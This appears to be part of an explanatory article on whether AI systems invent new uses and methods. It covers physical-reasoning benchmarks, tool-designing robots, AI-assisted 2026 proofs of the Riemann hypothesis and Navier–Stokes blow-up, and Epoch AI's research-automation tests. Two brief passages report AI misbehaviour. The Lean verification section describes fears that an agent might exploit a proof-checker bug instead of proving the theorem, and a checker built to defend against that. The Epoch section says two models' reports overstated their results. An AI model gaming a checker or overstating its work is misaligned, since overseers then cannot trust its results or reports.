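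Telling models to reason through each object's parts and properties made little difference. Qian and colleagues found the same with 100 problems from MacGyver, an older test that asks, for example, how to get debris out of a deep pool with a short skimmer, long tongs, a broken pool noodle and leaking goggles. When Yufei Tian and colleagues introduced MacGyver in 2024, they gave its problems to both people and models. People did well on familiar kinds of problem but struggled when they lacked specialist knowledge. The models tried a wider range of problems but often proposed physically impossible actions.

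### The same test with pictures

*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, gives models a picture of a room and lets them select objects and their parts to view close up before answering. People checked and corrected all 333 tasks.

In one task, a metal towel hook presses into a painted bathroom wall, and the user needs something small to prevent dents and scratches. The intended answer is one of the rubber pads from the ends of a shower curtain rod. An 8-billion-parameter model inspected a towel and chose it because it was soft. It rejected the rod as too rigid without inspecting the pads. After extra training, the same model inspected the towel first, then the rod, where it found the pads and chose them because they were small, durable and unlikely to slip.

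The best model without extra training, Qwen3-VL-32B, found the intended object and part in 24.0% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so in 19.2%. The two models seem to have failed in different ways. When GPT-5.4 chose the wrong object, it had looked at the right one only 22% of the time, so it may often not have considered that object. Qwen3-VL-32B had looked at the right object in 75% of such cases but still chose another.

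Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 15.6% to 41.7%, and the model needed a third as many turns. The model learned to inspect objects systematically and to prefer explanations that matched the pictures over plausible but unsupported ones. The test used different scenes and objects from the training, so the model hadn't memorised the answers. However, both sets of tasks came from the same database, so it may partly have learned what kind of answer is common in that database.

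### How far to trust the answer keys

Both tests accept only one answer, although everyday problems often have several. A folded cloth might also protect the bathroom wall, and taking a pad off a shower rod could make the rod slip. Other intended answers are easier to defend. In one task, damp hair and soap block a sink's narrow overflow slot, and the intended tool is the plastic comb from a beard trimmer, which is clearly safer than the razor blade that one model chose.

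In the written test, GPT-5.2 also checked whether each intended answer was better than the alternatives. Qian and colleagues removed objects that the model judged to be as good or better, and they argue that having a single answer makes models easier to compare. People who reviewed a sample of the intended answers, along with the reasons for them, rated them 3.58 out of 5 for persuasiveness. That is decent, but not high enough to assume that anyone who chose differently was wrong. GPT-5.2 itself gave the intended answer only 18% of the time, so coming up with a problem to fit an unusual use is evidently much easier than finding that use when given the problem.

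Some other findings also differed between the two tests. In the written test, models did better when the intended use was more natural and when the other objects had similar uses. In the picture-based test, more natural uses were no easier, and objects with similar uses made the task harder. The gap between finding the object and finding the part appeared in both tests, so it is more reliable than these findings.

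There don't seem to be any published scores on either test for the leading models of late 2026. ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen rapidly, so results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 may be a poor guide to how well their successors would do. The gains from training a small model suggest that at least some of the weakness is easy to fix.

### Robots that improvise and design tools

Carrying out an idea with a robot is a stricter test than naming a part. In 2023 Mengdi Xu and colleagues built RoboTool, in which a language model reads a description of a robot's surroundings, identifies the relevant physical facts, makes a plan and writes code to carry it out. In one task, a four-legged robot had to cross a gap between two sofas that was too wide for it. It pushed a surfboard across the gap and walked over it. Using a surfboard as a bridge is the kind of new use Köhler cared about. But the robot started with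 a set of ready-made skills, and the description already listed the objects with their sizes and positions, so the system didn't have to pick out the surfboard in a cluttered room.

Other systems design new tools. In VLMgineer, a 2025 project, a model that can process images writes code for a tool's shape and for the movements that use it. A simulator tests many designs, and the model modifies and combines the best ones. The VLMgineer paper reports that the resulting tools outperformed everyday human-made tools on the project's simulated tasks. The system can go through many failed designs in simulation before it settles on one, whereas an ape has to experiment with real sticks. If the simulator counts as the system's world model, VLMgineer does inventive planning, using a search procedure that engineers wrote.

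Neither project tested apes on the same problems, and no other study seems to have compared an AI system with apes on inventing a use for an object. Vale and colleagues' puzzle box could make such a comparison possible. A robot with suitable hands could attempt the same four levels with the same pile of useful and useless tools, without a written description of what each one is for. It would need enough practice at gripping and pushing that a failure wouldn't just reflect clumsiness, but no practice at joining or unfolding tools.

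## Inventing new methods in mathematics and research

Until recently, only people had invented new methods for solving famous problems in mathematics. In 2026 AI systems did so for two such problems, though people chose the problems and helped with the work. In the same year, AI models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and they did little better than chance at picking the more promising of two research proposals. AI systems may have done better at proofs because a computer can check them, because agents can make a huge number of attempts, or because mathematicians steered the work. The evidence doesn't yet show which of these explanations are right.

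### Checkable and open-ended goals

A goal is *checkable* if a fixed procedure can decide whether a result reaches it, without anyone's judgement. Proving a theorem is the best example. In Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, a computer checks every step of the proof, much as VAL checks a Blocksworld plan.

An *open-ended* goal has no such test. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) gives the example of explaining how part of a neural network works. A list of every calculation would be accurate, but researchers would value it much less than an insight into what the calculations achieve, and no program can measure that difference.

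Inventing a better way to train AI models falls in between. Researchers can measure how much a method improves a model, but each measurement requires an experiment, and there is no score at which the work is finished.

Checking also helps before a proof is finished. A long proof consists of many smaller results, called lemmas, and the planner can rely on a lemma once Lean has accepted it. Errors can't build up as they do in other long tasks, because the planner can redo each step until Lean accepts it. But Lean doesn't show which lemmas will be useful. Someone still has to choose an approach, and it may take weeks of correct work to discover that the choice was bad.

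### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If it holds, then for every x from 2,657 upward

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln(x) / 8π

where π(x) is the number of primes up to x and li(x) is an estimate from a smooth formula. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

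On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The line of attack started from an analogy. Mathematicians had long since proved a version of the hypothesis for *function fields*, where polynomials play the part of whole numbers. One of their proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, limits how many points a curve can have by building a function that is zero at all of them. If the function has degree D and is zero m times over at each of N points, then

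mN ≤ D, so N ≤ D / m

because a function can't have more zeros than its degree allows. Mathematicians call m the *multiplicity*, and a larger m gives a tighter limit. To find it, they use derivatives. For example, x² is zero twice over at 0, because both x² and its derivative are zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so Stepanov's argument doesn't carry over to them directly.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how the two got around this obstacle. Alpöge had a simplified problem in which two quite different ideas worked together, and steered Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. This led them to *theta lifts*, operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Each lift in a chain would serve the same purpose as one extra multiplicity.

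Claude then proposed a chain of about √X lifts for primes up to X, or roughly a million lifts for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge singles out this choice of length as the most startling step. Theta lifts were an established tool, but using a chain of them in place of multiplicity seems to have been new, so the plan was inventive in the same way as using a surfboard as a bridge.

Alpöge therefore chose the problem and the analogy, and Claude devised much of what followed. Alpöge admits to little command of the mathematics in the later steps and says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". They also built on other work. The timeline that Mowshowitz summarises runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16, less than six weeks later.

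The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the proof needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician and that current AI couldn't have found it alone. An earlier attempt gives this some support, since Anthropic reports that Claude failed to prove the hypothesis then, though it found a lesser new result. But Claude may also have improved between the two attempts, and the second could draw on OpenAI's October result.

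### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, as 17 million lines of code. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after volunteers had established four things:

1. The statement is right. Experts had already vetted the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors.
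3. The code proves that exact statement, and not one that merely looks like it. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The reasoning is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted an exported copy of the proof that couldn't run any hidden code.

The fourth point matters more when an AI system writes the proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that some people feared an agent might exploit a bug in Lean instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had never seen an agent try this without being told to, but AI models had recently helped people find several bugs in proof checkers. He therefore built a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and this checker also accepted the Riemann proof.

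*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, which also passed. Viewed as a plan, the original proof was valid but very far from the shortest, as Gemini's plans often were in the harder Blocksworld tasks.

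A checked proof can still be hard to learn from. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI models. On November 22 it ran to 265 pages and still assumed 13 hypotheses without proving them, relying on the Lean code for the missing arguments. Until people understand the method, they can't say exactly how much of it is new or where else it would work.

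### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and f any outside force. The term (u·∇)u can speed the flow up, while ν∇²u smooths it out. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed somewhere becomes infinite in a finite time.

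OpenAI chose the problem after hearing on September 1, 2026 that others might have solved it or one like it. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company describes rumours that two of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize problems had been solved. OpenAI set its agents to work on all the unsolved Millennium problems and a few others. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the agents ran on an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". They found a solution on September 5, after 88 hours.

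The agents' solution is a flow that blows up. Smithsonian Magazine describes it as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti. The flow starts smooth, and TVP World notes that a smooth outside force acts on it, which the official problem allows. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the argument into Lean and checking it.

About 10,000 agents took part, and on this problem alone they sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, roughly a million books' worth of text. How much humans contributed is less clear. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* adds that researchers passed key ideas between teams of agents, which one researcher compared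 to a bumblebee cross-pollinating flowers. Unlike a bee, though, a researcher who decides that an idea is worth passing on has made a judgement about the line of attack.

### Whose method was it?

The night before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted that he and Alpöge had been exploring similar research. Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up their method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months couldn't have influenced its model. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* also reports that OpenAI has denied all the allegations.

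In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes as stronger than OpenAI's. Their flow blows up without any outside force. The proof makes it more believable that they had a promising method in September, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI's agents got the idea from them.

The dispute bears on how much the agents invented. If someone had told them which method to try, they would have had far less to search through, and their main achievement would have been carrying out a very hard plan. Even the rumour was useful, because OpenAI learned from it that the problem could probably be solved with current tools. Alpöge and Claude had no such assurance about the Riemann hypothesis.

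### Failing to invent a training method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to come up with an AI training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they already knew about it.

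The comparison sets a somewhat high bar for the models. People noticed the human method because it worked, and many other researchers' ideas had presumably failed. A typical researcher with the same budget might not have matched it either. Still, a 2% gain is close to nothing, and the newer models' failure suggests that coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

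On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept to their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Keeping to first attempts and preferring their own work probably reinforce each other, since a model that overrates its first attempt has little reason to make a second. A proof checker would correct this at once by rejecting an invalid attempt.

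In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) saw a similar split between doing research and judging it. They gave agents two research questions that people had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that competent engineering doesn't guarantee worthwhile research.

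### Rediscovering published findings

Du and Chung found more promising results with Station, a simulated research community in which six AI agents choose their own directions, run experiments and read each other's papers. They gave the agents the main questions from three published papers, hid the findings and turned off web access. They divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts beforehand, and another model judged how many of those parts appeared in the agents' final reports. The other systems in the table got the same questions and the same total time for experiments.

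| Research question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2, with three different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a Sokoban agent plan internally? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs follow a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do certain networks remember things over time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| **Average** | **62.7%** | **15.4%** | **14.4–20.6%** |

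The first question comes from Bush and colleagues' study of the Sokoban agent. Station's agents could mostly read the plan out of the network, but they were worse at changing it, and they did not discover that the network plans from both ends at once. Chung also worked on the original study, so at least one of Station's designers already knew its findings.

These papers may also have been in the models' training data, since Bush and colleagues published theirs in 2025. That can't explain most of Station's lead, because the other systems used some of the same models and found much less. How Station organised the work seems to have mattered a great deal. A supervising agent held the others to their chosen direction for a set time, and every 50 rounds the agents had to consider whether a human researcher would find their work important. Without these two features, the score on the Sokoban question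 fell to 57.9%, mostly because the agents kept collecting simple findings and built on them less.

Du and Chung compare this habit to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. On the memory question, the human researchers had wanted to know how the networks forget, but many agents tried to make the networks remember more, which gave the agents a score to improve.

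One of the Sokoban paper's authors also rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond its findings. Three-quarters got one or two points out of five, because they pursued small details that would reveal little about the main question. However, some of Station's work was both new and useful. In a separate study of how one model can pass a preference to another through unrelated data, the agents found a way to restore the effect when it had failed. The researchers chose this finding from a larger set, so it doesn't show how often the agents produce something useful.

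### Choosing what to try

A research plan depends on choosing a promising idea before anyone knows whether it will work. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) tested this judgement in *TASTE*, in which models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

That 60% is weak evidence of any judgement. Someone flipping a coin would do at least as well about 4% of the time, and the best of several coin-flippers would do so more often. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, and *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports that two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These results show no progress, although newer models have improved quickly at many other kinds of planning.

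Small differences in judgement add up over a long project, just as small errors do. If a project depends on five such choices, someone who is right 77% of the time would get all five right in 27% of projects, and a model that is right 60% of the time would do so in 8%. Real researchers can turn back after a wrong choice, so judgement matters less if turning back is easy. The experts' labels are only opinions about which proposal is better. A stricter test would be to carry out both proposals and compare the results.

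### Why did the proofs go better?

The most obvious explanation is that computers can check proofs, but that can't be the whole explanation unless a check has to be exact and take little computation to help enough. Automatic checking lets developers reward a model for millions of correct answers in training, and lets agents discard bad attempts as they work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. But Epoch could measure how well a training method worked, and its models still did badly. Station's features also raised the agents' score without making their goals any easier to check.

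The number of attempts may matter more. If each attempt has an independent chance q of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 0.1% in ten independent attempts and 63% in 10,000. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the text that OpenAI's agents wrote about Navier–Stokes would cost $1.3 million, whereas Epoch's models cost thousands of dollars to run. But copies of one model aren't really independent, and may all overlook the same idea, as the planning program in the train-yard game overlooked the push. Extra attempts also help only if the agents can recognise a success, so this explanation partly depends on the first.

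Many attempts can also distort the comparison. OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem and announced a solution to only one, whereas Epoch picked a single training method in advance. Comparing OpenAI's best result from several problems with Epoch's result on one chosen problem makes the contrast look larger than it is.

Human guidance explains the Riemann proof best, since Alpöge supplied the kind of judgement that TASTE measures. It explains the Navier–Stokes work better if the researchers brought in the central idea than if they only passed ideas around. Station's agents had no human help during their runs, but people had written their questions, prepared their experiments and built in advice about what makes research worthwhile.

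OpenAI also used an internal model stronger than any it had released, while Epoch's invention test used models from earlier in the year. This difference in models can't easily explain the findings of Epoch's November review, in which some of the newest public models still reused old ideas and stuck with their first attempts.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether too few attempts limit the model by giving the same model 10 and then 100 times Epoch's original budget. If its share of the human gain kept rising, lack of money for experiments would be a large part of the problem. If its share soon levelled off, the model would probably be repeating similar ideas. They would also need to count the different ideas it tried, because a model that keeps to its first attempt can leave most of its budget unused.

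To test how much checkability matters, researchers could give two groups of AI agents the same unsolved mathematics problems and the same budget, but let only one group use Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, while it worked. Lean would then check both groups' final answers. If the group with Lean solved many more problems, that would show that feedback during the search matters. A small difference would point to what the models had learned in training.

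To test the effect of guidance, researchers could return to the Riemann hypothesis as it stood in early October. Some copies of Claude would get only the question, a second group would also be told about Stepanov's argument, and a third would get both of these and Alpöge's simplified problem. The model would have to be trained before November 20, since later models may have learned the proof.

OpenAI could probably answer part of the question without a new experiment, by checking its agents' 2.7 million messages for when the idea of the stretching vortex first appeared, how many other approaches the agents had dropped by then, and whether a researcher had just given them a hint. If the idea came from a person, the dates of Buckmaster's unpublished drafts would also matter.
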